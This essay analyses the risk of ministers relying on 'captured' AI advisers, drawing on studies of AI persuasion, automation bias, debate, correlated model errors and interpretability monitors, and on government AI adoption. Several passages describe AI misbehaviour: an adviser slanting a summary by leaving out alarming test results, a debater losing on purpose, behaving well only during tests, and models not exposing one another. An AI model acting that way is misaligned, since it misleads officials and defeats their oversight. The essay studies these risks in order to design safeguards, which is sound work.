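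The forecasting results could encourage this kind of misplaced trust, because they are impressive and the minister's question sounds like a forecasting question. People in AI safety may make this mistake before she does. Alexander writes that politicians are hard to convince of the value of forecasts, but that many people in AI safety already take them seriously. If AI systems could forecast AI progress, these people could quickly start using their forecasts to decide on policy and grants. They would then be relying on AI forecasters for one of the subjects that forecasters have the worst records on.

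## Whether people can catch bad advice

The break-even rule depends heavily on how often somebody catches bad advice before it does damage. The minister's staff caught a fifth of it in some examples and half in others, but both figures were invented. Experiments now give a rough idea of the real rate. Some measure how far an AI system can change people's minds, and others give people an AI adviser without telling them that it is wrong.

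### Whether the truth has an advantage

A captured adviser would have a harder job than a loyal one if true claims were easier to argue for than false ones, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI's persuasiveness depends most on how many claims it makes. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the average set-up moved them 9.4 points further than a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive set-up would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start.

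The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. A model told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point.

The researchers also checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. But the changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When told to rely on information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of those were inaccurate. However, the models don't seem to have persuaded people because of the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more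 persuasive. A captured adviser may therefore have little need to lie, as long as it has plenty of facts to choose from.

People are bad at noticing the false claims too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems competed with elite debaters, including four world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the speaker had lied. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points and the debaters by 8.3. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

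Conspiracy theories allow a more direct test, because an AI can argue for or against them. Earlier research found that talking to an AI can reduce belief in such theories, and *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended this finding to theories about events that are still unfolding. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The difference in size between these two effects could easily be due to chance. The standard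 version had similar effects in both directions. Participants found the AI that promoted the theories more informative than the one that debunked them, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

The truth did have an advantage when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. The model then raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11. It still misled some people with mostly true statements, by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. The minister's adviser would do the same if it left four test results out of its summary.

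Among newer models, GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. So people were protected mainly by the model's refusal to mislead them, which a minister can't count on if her adviser is captured.

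Costello and colleagues did find some encouraging signs. Debunking a theory changed people's beliefs by 40 points or more in 16% of cases, compared with 7% for promoting one. People were also much less willing to post in support of a theory than against one, even when the AI had changed their private beliefs about equally. After the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims, average belief fell to almost six points below its starting level. But the researchers knew who had been misled and which claims were false. A minister's staff might know neither, and a summary of true statements would contain no false claims for them to rebut.

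### From one conversation to years of advice

An online volunteer who talks to a stranger for ten minutes is a poor proxy for a minister, who has staff, other sources and a lot to lose from a mistake. A minister also knows more about her subject, which might help a little. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

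The effect of daily use is harder to predict. Costello and colleagues found that people were easier to persuade if they trusted AI more, but harder to persuade if they used it often. An official with a good adviser will probably come to trust it and use it often, so the two effects would work against each other.

The effects of a single conversation also fade. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading helps a voter who talks to a chatbot once, but not a minister who has to decide within days. An adviser she consults regularly can also repeat its arguments. If a conversation each month added 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survived from one month to the next, the total would level off at about 17 points.

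Participants in these experiments already had opinions, which the AI tried to change. The minister may have no opinion about a new model until she reads her adviser's summary, so the adviser could influence her without having to change her mind. The experiments probably understate the danger in this respect, but they may overstate it in another, because participants had little chance to check what they heard and no colleagues with a reason to disagree. The finding most likely to apply to officials is that people can't tell true claims from false ones just by listening. The experiments don't show how far an official's views would move.

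### When the adviser is wrong

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* describes three experiments on decisions rather than opinions. In them, 1,372 people solved reasoning problems where the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some problems correctly and give confident wrong answers to others. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), those with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

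In one of these experiments, people who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. So they caught about a fifth of the bad advice. At that rate, relying on the adviser in the minister's example was worth −0.25, even though she was 95% sure it was loyal.

People can catch more bad advice when they have a reason to. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants rejected 42% of the faulty advice, up from 20%, when they earned a small bonus for right answers and learned at once whether each answer was right. In the minister's example, a detection rate of 42% would raise the value of relying on the adviser from −0.25 to +0.08. But she can't find out as she signs whether the model was safe to release, and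 payment may not help much when the advice is bad. In another experiment, the AI was usually wrong, and people who could consult it got 9% of the questions right, compared with 27% for people without it. Payment raised the 9% only to 16%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. People admitted they didn't know the answer 44% of the time without the AI, but only 3% of the time with it.

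Expertise helps people catch bad advice, though less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. To establish the product's credibility, the researchers made its first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. A captured adviser that was willing to wait would also earn trust before misleading people, though it would probably mislead them less often. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

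| Radiologists | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were much harder to mislead than the others, yet they misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI got wrong. The ministry would have trouble finding staff with that much experience judging advanced AI models, because the models haven't existed long enough.

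An adviser's explanations may not help the staff catch its mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about teaching. When the AI gave a wrong suggestion without explaining it, the tutors went wrong 66% of the time and the online workers 75.5%. When the AI explained its reasoning, the two groups' error rates no longer differed significantly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't reliably prevent people from following bad advice and sometimes make them trust it more. It adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, which is a concern for the minister's question. Simple labels don't seem to help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling people that an AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive.

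Results are better in some settings closer to ordinary use. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared notes by physicians who had and hadn't received a chatbot's assessment. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, so the physicians don't seem to have been copying the chatbot. But the researchers didn't plant any wrong advice, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have caught it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people made choices in 30 kinds of task, some after talking to a measurably flattering AI. On average the AI made their choices less polarised, perhaps because it still mentioned considerations they had neglected. An adviser can evidently flatter people without making their decisions worse, at least when it isn't trying to mislead them.

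The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "automation bias" for relying too much on automated advice and discounting evidence against it. According to the report, this undermines people's competence by discouraging them from reasoning and checking for themselves. In the experiments with faulty advisers, people had the AI at hand when they were tested, so the results don't show whether their own skill declined. If skill does decline in a ministry, the staff will catch less bad advice each year, and the minister may not notice because she won't know how much they are missing.

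### Setting two AI systems against each other

If people can't find the flaw in an argument, another AI might find it for them. Irving and colleagues proposed a method based on this idea, called debate, in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems, often copies of the same model, receive opposite answers to a question. Each argues for its answer and then responds to the other over a fixed number of rounds. A judge who knows less than either of them, usually a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. Developers can also use debate to train AI systems by rewarding the winner.

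The method relies on the hope that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. Suppose one copy of the minister's adviser argues for releasing the new model and cites thirty-six reassuring or mildly worrying test results. The copy arguing for a delay replies that the company ran forty tests and points to the pages with the other four. The minister can check those pages herself without having to read the whole file or work out on her own that something is missing.

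*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large test with human judges, which had 507 participants. They judged pairs of claims, one true and one false, about little-known subjects in science and technology, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers made sure that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the claims, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Judges chose the true claim 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. In a comparison group, a single AI argued for one of the claims, which was false in half of the sessions, and answered the judge's questions. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

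That is a real improvement, but random guessing would be right half the time. Judges did better when they felt very sure of their answer. In a larger group that included people who went on to discuss the debate with others, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of those in which the judge reported at least 85% confidence. Judges reported that much confidence in only about 28% of judgements.

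Combining judges' verdicts also helped. When the researchers pooled the votes of small groups and gave more weight to confident members, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. The minister could easily apply this by having several officials read the same debate and write down their verdicts before discussing it.

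Other research is mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, but a single AI arguing for an assigned answer did not help. Carro and colleagues note that in earlier experiments debate worked when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but didn't consistently help without that advantage. A debate about a company's long safety file is closer to the first case, because the debaters can read all of it and the minister can't.

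The comparison with a single AI may also make debate look better than it is. The lone AI in these experiments had to defend whatever answer it was given, whereas a loyal adviser can give the answer it thinks is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) says its authors knew of no published test in which human judges using debate or a similar method did better than people who only consulted a leading model. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, a minister who follows it will do far better than one who is right 58% of the time after a debate. Debate is therefore a poor replacement for ordinary advice, but it is more promising as a safeguard for the few decisions on which the minister has reason to fear that her adviser is captured.

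Letting another AI judge the debates would save her time, but it looks risky. When Carro and colleagues used AI judges without giving them false beliefs first, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. They also cite a study of debate in training in which debaters learned to exploit a judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes research on four games in which debate worked best of the methods tested for letting a weaker system oversee a stronger one. But all of the methods worked less well as the gap in ability between the two systems grew.

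If both debaters are copies of a captured adviser that favors releasing the new model, the copy arguing for a delay may lose on purpose. It could make a respectable case without mentioning the four missing tests. Training that rewards winning should discourage this, but a debater that prioritized the minister's decision over winning might have learned to try to win only during training. The minister could reduce the risk by getting the second debater from another company.

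### A second adviser from another company

Suppose each of two advisers misses a serious fault in a safety file 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss the fault 4% of the time. If they always miss the same faults, both miss it 20% of the time and the second adviser adds nothing. In between, the chance that both miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8,

where *r* is the correlation between their misses.

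Researchers have measured this kind of correlation, though mostly on tasks far removed from a minister's. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used AI systems to judge which of two answers to a question was better. The errors of leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42. That was about the same as for models in Google's Gemini family, which correlated at 0.40, so changing developers made little difference. Errors by a leading model and an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, had a correlation of only 0.07. If the same correlations held for missed faults, the results would be as follows:

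| Pair of advisers | Correlation | Both miss the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 4% |
| A leading model and an open-weight model | 0.07 | 5% |
| Leading models from different developers | 0.42 | 11% |
| Identical | 1 | 20% |

A weaker second adviser can thus be more useful than a stronger one. If the open-weight model missed 30% of faults instead of 20%, it and the leading model would both miss a fault about 7% of the time, still less than the 11% for two leading models. The minister would have to deal with more false alarms, since she would have to investigate whenever either adviser raised a concern.

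Models probably share errors because developers train them on much of the same data and in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while guessing would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models from Google and the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. If that continues, a second model's opinion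 will be less useful just as officials come to rely on AI more.

Adding more advisers doesn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, though fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

Taking a majority vote among models can even be less accurate than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. A minister who took a vote would therefore discard many correct answers. She would do better to have her staff look at the file whenever the models disagree, especially if a lone dissenting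 model cites a page they can check.

These figures all apply to honest errors. If the first adviser is captured, it can't be relied on to point out the fault, so the chance of missing it is the second adviser's 20%. That assumes the second adviser reads the original file, because it can't find missing tests in a summary that leaves them out. The second adviser must also be loyal, which depends partly on what the minister is worried about. A rival developer's model would probably not share the first developer's favouritism toward its own products. But both companies might prefer that ministers never delay a model, and models with aims of their own might not expose each other.

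### Reading the adviser's internal activity

Debates and second opinions examine what an AI adviser says. But an adviser can mislead people without lying, by leaving things out. In that case, what it was computing when it chose what to omit may be a better clue that the advice is bad. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing by studying its internal activity.

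*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate this activity into ordinary language. A network's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers. The researchers train one model to turn the list into a written description and another to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. They train the two together so that the description carries as much of the information in the numbers as possible.

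Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Finding such cases could help because a clean record is weak evidence if a model behaves well only during tests. If the adviser had internally marked the four alarming results as obstacles to the release and then left them out of the minister's summary, a translation might also reveal that, even though every sentence in the summary was true.

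Such methods are increasingly needed because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported a similar trend in its own models. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from seeking a complete account of how neural networks work toward safety research that could be useful within about 18 months. Lindsey gives the decline in written reasoning as one reason to improve, test and use tools that inspect internal activity directly. These tools are not yet a main safeguard.

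Monitors might still be useful in a supporting role. Suppose an adviser makes 500 recommendations a year and slants five of them, and a monitor flags 90% of the slanted ones and 1% of the others. It would flag nine or ten a year, about half of them slanted, and the ministry's staff could recheck them all. Rechecking fifty recommendations at random would take more work and would miss all five slanted ones more often than not.

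Nobody has shown that a monitor can detect slanted advice this well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, so a plausible description may be wrong. A monitor might also miss an unplanned bias, such as a slight preference for the developer's own products, because there may be no intention to mislead for it to find. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

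The minister also has to trust whoever runs the monitor. With most leading models, only the developer can see the internal activity, so a developer that had captured its own adviser would be checking itself. A ministry that used an open-weight model could run the monitor itself, though its adviser would probably be somewhat less capable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained translators for several popular open-weight models.

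## Whether officials will rely on AI advice anyway

A ministry that plans ahead can arrange debates, second opinions and monitors for its AI adviser, but an official who opens a chatbot on her own probably has none of these safeguards. How often officials do this matters because the good or harm from acceleration depends on what they would have done without it. A purpose-built adviser might make an official's decision safer if she would otherwise have asked a general chatbot, and riskier if she would have asked her staff.

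### Drafting, summarising and advising

*No 10 says PM writes 'most of his own speeches'* (Lloyd, November 2026) reported that an aide to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had asked ChatGPT how to make a speech "a little more emotive". Downing Street said it hadn't used the suggestions, according to *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (EconoTimes, 2026). The aide already had a draft and wanted help with its tone, so the AI had little chance to influence a decision.

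Summaries can have more influence. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, found that the Home Office uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision. One summarises the applicant's case and the other searches for relevant policy. Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and spot checks found higher error rates than the pilot had. If a summary left out something important, those experts would almost certainly never check that summary.

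Some leaders ask AI for advice directly. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in 2025 that he used ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on policy (Tavares, 2025, *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*). *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, an April 2026 study of Germany, Switzerland and the UK by AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountable algorithms, includes two examples from Germany. The chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he had tried an AI tool on a pensions bill and was astonished by what it offered, "even down to specific wording". The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often used chatbots, particularly Claude, for one or two hours a day. He gives the AI his unstructured thoughts, asks it to organise them and add two or three ideas, and usually repeats this four or five times.

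When AlgorithmWatch requested Wildberger's prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he hadn't used chatbots as minister. A similar request in the UK produced seven questions that Peter Kyle had put to ChatGPT as technology secretary. In one, he asked why small and medium-sized businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for more prompts as "vexatious".

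Both men were responsible for technology policy, where AI developers have a lot at stake. Kyle's question is a good example, because a developer would like a technology secretary to blame slow adoption on regulation rather than on its product. There is no evidence that ChatGPT's answer was slanted or that Kyle acted on it.

AlgorithmWatch also describes a case in which a chatbot may have determined a policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs, including high rates on very poor countries that rarely buy American goods. Observers worked out a formula that produced the rates, and found that several chatbots suggested the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits, with a warning that it was extremely simplistic. AlgorithmWatch accepts that nobody can prove the connection, and economists in the administration could have come up with a simple formula themselves.

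In other cases officials have chosen the goal and left much of the detail to AI. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, planned to use an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* argues that such a tool serves people with a partisan agenda rather than providing objective analysis. Officials did set the goal, but if the tool selects which rules to eliminate, it could still influence thousands of decisions that no official examines closely.

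Some governments restrict how officials use AI. Hosford (2026) reported in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that Irish departments allow civil servants to use some AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or the media. Australia's industry department says it doesn't use AI without human oversight to make decisions that affect people, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*. Under a rule like Australia's, the person who makes the final decision may still rely on an AI summary.

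### Soldiers and intelligence analysts

Adoption has been fastest in the American military. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had 80,000 users when it launched in December 2025 and 1.5 million six months later (Constantin 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). It began with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok were added around the start of September, when the platform was open to 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). A report later that month said the platform had more than 2 million users in one week, equal to about two-thirds of those staff (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

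A count of users doesn't show what they use the platform for. A logistics clerk who asks for help with a spreadsheet and a general who asks whether to send troops each count as one user. The new models are meant to support planning, logistics, administration and mission operations, according to Free Press Journal's *US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil* (2026).

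*Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using GenAI.mil to write reports for Congress, which oversees them. Congress could therefore receive slanted information from an AI system without adopting one itself.

Intelligence services use commercial models too. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* describes cases that Anthropic uncovered in China, Mali and Iran. Chinese officials used Claude to automate daily intelligence reports, and a single office that monitors religious affairs replaced many teams of analysts and produced thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

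Chinese officials also used Claude to judge how politically sensitive people's social media posts were and to pick possible targets for questioning or closer monitoring. Choosing targets, whether for surveillance or for attack, differs from advising on policy. A targeting system can do terrible harm while doing exactly what its users want, so the harm isn't evidence of capture. These cases show that officials will rely on AI when lives or liberty are at stake, but they don't show that officials would let AI decide how to regulate AI. A daily intelligence report is closer to the minister's briefing, because leaders may use it to decide what to worry about.

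### The same question with a different name

AlgorithmWatch also tested how language models respond to the kind of prompt an official might write. In one test, a policy analyst asked a model to reply to two emails about regulating AI, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, and one from the office of Merz, who leads the centre-right. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported. In the model's reply to Esken's office, the evidence favoured strong regulation, while in its reply to Merz's office, the evidence favoured caution about sweeping regulation. Both replies gave a confidence level of medium.

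An adviser that flatters two ministers with opposite views would behave this way. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also expressed opposite worries, so the model may have been responding to those instead of the names. The analyst had also asked it to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. Even so, both replies had a heading that described them as evidence-based assessments, and an official who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

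In another test, models rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power. When the prompt attributed the argument to a university economics institute, the rating was 0.78 out of 1. When it attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power, the rating fell to 0.58 because the model treated the attribution as implausible. But people often take an argument more seriously when it comes from someone who would normally reject it. If a group known for its warnings about AI told the minister that the new model was safe, her chatbot might discount the opinion when she ought to give it more weight.

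These were small-scale tests, and AlgorithmWatch doesn't claim to know how common such reversals are. Sometimes similar changes had no such effect, or the model's answer included a note that the prompt called for support of a particular view. The errors didn't consistently favour anyone, so they don't look like capture. But if an irrelevant detail can move a rating by 0.20, a small bias toward the developer would be hard to notice in a single answer.

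### If the alternative is a general chatbot

These cases support an argument for acceleration. The argument is that officials are busy and chatbots are convenient, so if nobody designs and tests a good AI adviser for government, officials will use whatever chatbot is available. Tavares, who runs a company that sells AI policy analysis, argues that governments need systems that draw on verified data and leave a record that users can check. But general chatbots are much cheaper. In 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce for $1 a year.

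Authoritarian governments' use of Claude suggests that withholding one tool may do little to reduce reliance on AI. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but it has seen such users move to open models, and Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform on other models.

The benefit of a purpose-built adviser depends on how many officials already use a chatbot. In the earlier example where staff caught a fifth of the bad advice, the chatbot was worth −0.63 and the purpose-built adviser −0.25. Suppose a ministry launches the adviser and everyone switches to it. Each official who used the chatbot gains 0.38, and each who used no AI loses 0.25. The launch does more good than harm only if over 40% of officials used the chatbot before. If the others had been consulting human experts whose advice was worth 0.30, they lose 0.55 each, and the threshold rises to 59%.

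The argument that officials will rely on AI advice anyway best supports replacing chatbots they already rely on, and is a weak reason to recruit new users. A ministry could get most of the benefit by offering the adviser first to these existing users, such as Wildberger.

The argument also assumes that a purpose-built adviser would be better tested, but it may not be. Redbox, an AI assistant built for the British civil service, ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Swiss government's GovGPT runs on one from Meta. If the underlying model is captured, so is the tool. Adapting a model for government can also change its behaviour. Anthropic found that its Claude Gov model went along with apparent misuse more often than intended, but found little or no change in deception.

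### Who gets there first

Building tools later may not make people any less likely to come to depend on a bad one, because, as Forethought argues, "some tool is still going to get the first-mover advantage". People worried about trust lock-in might prefer that nobody hurry, but if they refuse to compete, they leave that advantage to others.

This is a good point about who should build the first widely trusted tool, but it doesn't settle how soon that tool should arrive. Suppose a careful developer's tool has a 95% chance of being loyal and a less careful competitor's has a 90% chance. If the careful developer stays out, the minister gets a tool that is 90% likely to be loyal. If it competes and has an even chance of winning, the figure rises to 92.5%. But if the competition makes both developers hurry, and hurrying lowers each tool's chance of loyalty by three percentage points, the figure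 falls to 89.5%, which is worse than if the careful developer had stayed out.

Being early may also matter less than Forethought's argument suggests. In summer 2025, Redbox had over 6,000 users who sent 30,000 messages a week, and the British government cited it as a success. By October the government was closing it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot Chat had become free to many departments. Redbox was early and purpose-built, but it lost to a product from a company already strong in office software. The Cabinet Office turned to Google's Gemini. Officials gave up a tool they had only recently adopted, which is mildly reassuring about lock-in. But departments may choose whatever comes with software they already use, so building a better adviser may not be enough to win officials' trust.

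### The case for adopting AI sooner

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US government should adopt AI faster, for three reasons. Advanced AI may cause crises too complex and too fast for a government working at its normal pace. If companies and lobbyists use powerful AI while regulators don't, elected institutions will lose influence over them. A government that delays may also have to adopt AI in a rush during a crisis, with little time to test it.

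When Vaintrob wrote in April 2025, public-sector workers reported using AI less than most Americans did, and private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. Vaintrob expected the gap to widen because governments have old computer systems, slow purchasing rules and too few technical staff, and because officials get little reward for trying something new. Vaintrob acknowledged that the gap might close if AI adoption became a top national priority. The military's GenAI.mil shows how quickly a department can move when its leaders want to, but the military was already an exception, with 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts.

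Vaintrob also recognises the danger of capture. Officials may unknowingly rely on systems that someone has shaped to advance an agenda, and the government may become less able to oversee the companies it buys from. Even steady adoption could backfire if it makes officials less wary or more eager to automate. Vaintrob therefore rejects a general policy of speeding up or slowing down, and would judge each measure by how much it helps adoption and how much risk it adds or removes. Hiring technical experts does well on both, because the experts can help a department use AI and test it independently.

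### Slow adoption as a safeguard

When Anthropic judges the risk from its models, it relies partly on governments being slow to adopt AI. Critics of acceleration can therefore object that a campaign for adoption would remove a safeguard before anything has replaced it. Slow adoption protects officials even if every test for disloyalty fails, because an AI adviser can't mislead officials who don't consult it.

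The cases from 2025 and 2026 weaken the claim that governments are slow to adopt AI. They include a tool with two million users in a week and the use of AI in every asylum decision. Legislatures may be more cautious, but reports written with AI already reach the US Congress.

These cases do less to undermine Anthropic's more specific assumption, that no major government relies on its models heavily enough for them to strongly influence high-stakes decisions. Wildberger comes closest to a counterexample, since he is a minister in a major government and often uses Claude. But he brings his own thoughts to it and reflects on its suggestions, and no source links its advice to a particular decision. The asylum tools influence serious decisions, but slanting them would gain an AI system little power. The assumption may well still hold, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it stopped holding,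 given that Wildberger's own ministry said he hadn't used chatbots as a minister.

Moving slowly could also make a later rush more dangerous, as Vaintrob warns. Suppose a ministry makes 100 major decisions a year, and its AI adviser is captured and slants all its advice. If the ministry adopts the adviser gradually, officials rely on it for 10 decisions in the first year, 20 in the second and 30 in the third. Staff catch the bad advice half the time, so 30 bad decisions get through over the three years. If the ministry waits, a crisis in the third year might force it to rely on the adviser for 60 decisions, with inexperienced staff who catch only a fifth of the bad advice, and 48 bad decisions would get through. If it waits but trains its staff in the meantime so that they catch half, 30 would get through, the same number as with gradual adoption.

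| | Bad decisions if a crisis comes | Bad decisions if no crisis comes |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt gradually | 30 | 30 |
| Wait without preparing | 48 | 0 |
| Wait, but train staff to catch bad advice | 30 | 0 |

With these invented figures, gradual adoption is safer than waiting unprepared only if a crisis is more than about 63% likely. Waiting while preparing is always at least as safe as either. The comparison leaves out the benefits of good advice, which would favour gradual adoption if the adviser were loyal. It also assumes that staff can learn to catch bad advice without relying on the adviser, perhaps by practising on old files with planted omissions. Such practice might not work as well as real experience, but it would do far less harm if the adviser were captured.

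Vaintrob recommends something similar for a government that adopts AI late, including teams of outside experts who could join it in an emergency. Vaintrob also advises choosing a few strong safeguards that are easy to follow, because officials in a crisis will drop burdensome ones.

### What to speed up if officials are using AI already

Better tests are worth having whether or not officials would have used AI anyway. A ministry could repeat AlgorithmWatch's tests on any chatbot its staff use, changing only the name of a politician or company, and warn staff about the results. The main risk is that officials read too much into a pass. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its list of tools for unclassified work after months of security testing. A secure tool can still give slanted advice, so whoever approves a tool should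 state what the testers looked for.

Keeping records of how officials use AI also adds little to their reliance on it. AlgorithmWatch points out that officials can follow British guidance to "review and validate AI outputs" only if they can identify what the AI contributed. It wants officials to show how they challenged or accepted the AI's choices. It also wants organisations to compare AI use across staff, because officials who ask an AI similar questions may mistake its similar answers for independent agreement. Such records would also help to test Anthropic's assumption that no government relies heavily on a model.

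A more capable adviser helps officials who already use a weaker tool, but it also attracts officials who would otherwise have asked a colleague. Vaintrob recommends that one agency's approval of an AI system carry over to others. This would make vetted tools easier to buy and help them compete with unvetted ones, but it could also lead departments that are supposed to check one another to rely on the same adviser, which raises the risk that they make the same mistakes. Departments could share test results and still choose different suppliers.

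General campaigns for adoption may make little difference, because governments are already running them. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI, according to *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (Koopman, 2026). Campaigning against adoption might also do little to slow it. The same effort could achieve more by persuading a ministry to test the tools it is about to buy.

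Encouraging officials to defer to AI is much harder to defend. Most of the cases so far involve officials who use AI to write, summarise or get a second opinion, and who can still disagree with it. A campaign for deference would make them less likely to disagree without making the AI any more likely to be loyal. The argument that officials will rely on AI anyway doesn't support such a campaign either, because a minister who is certain to consult a chatbot can still read the file herself and ask her officials what they think.
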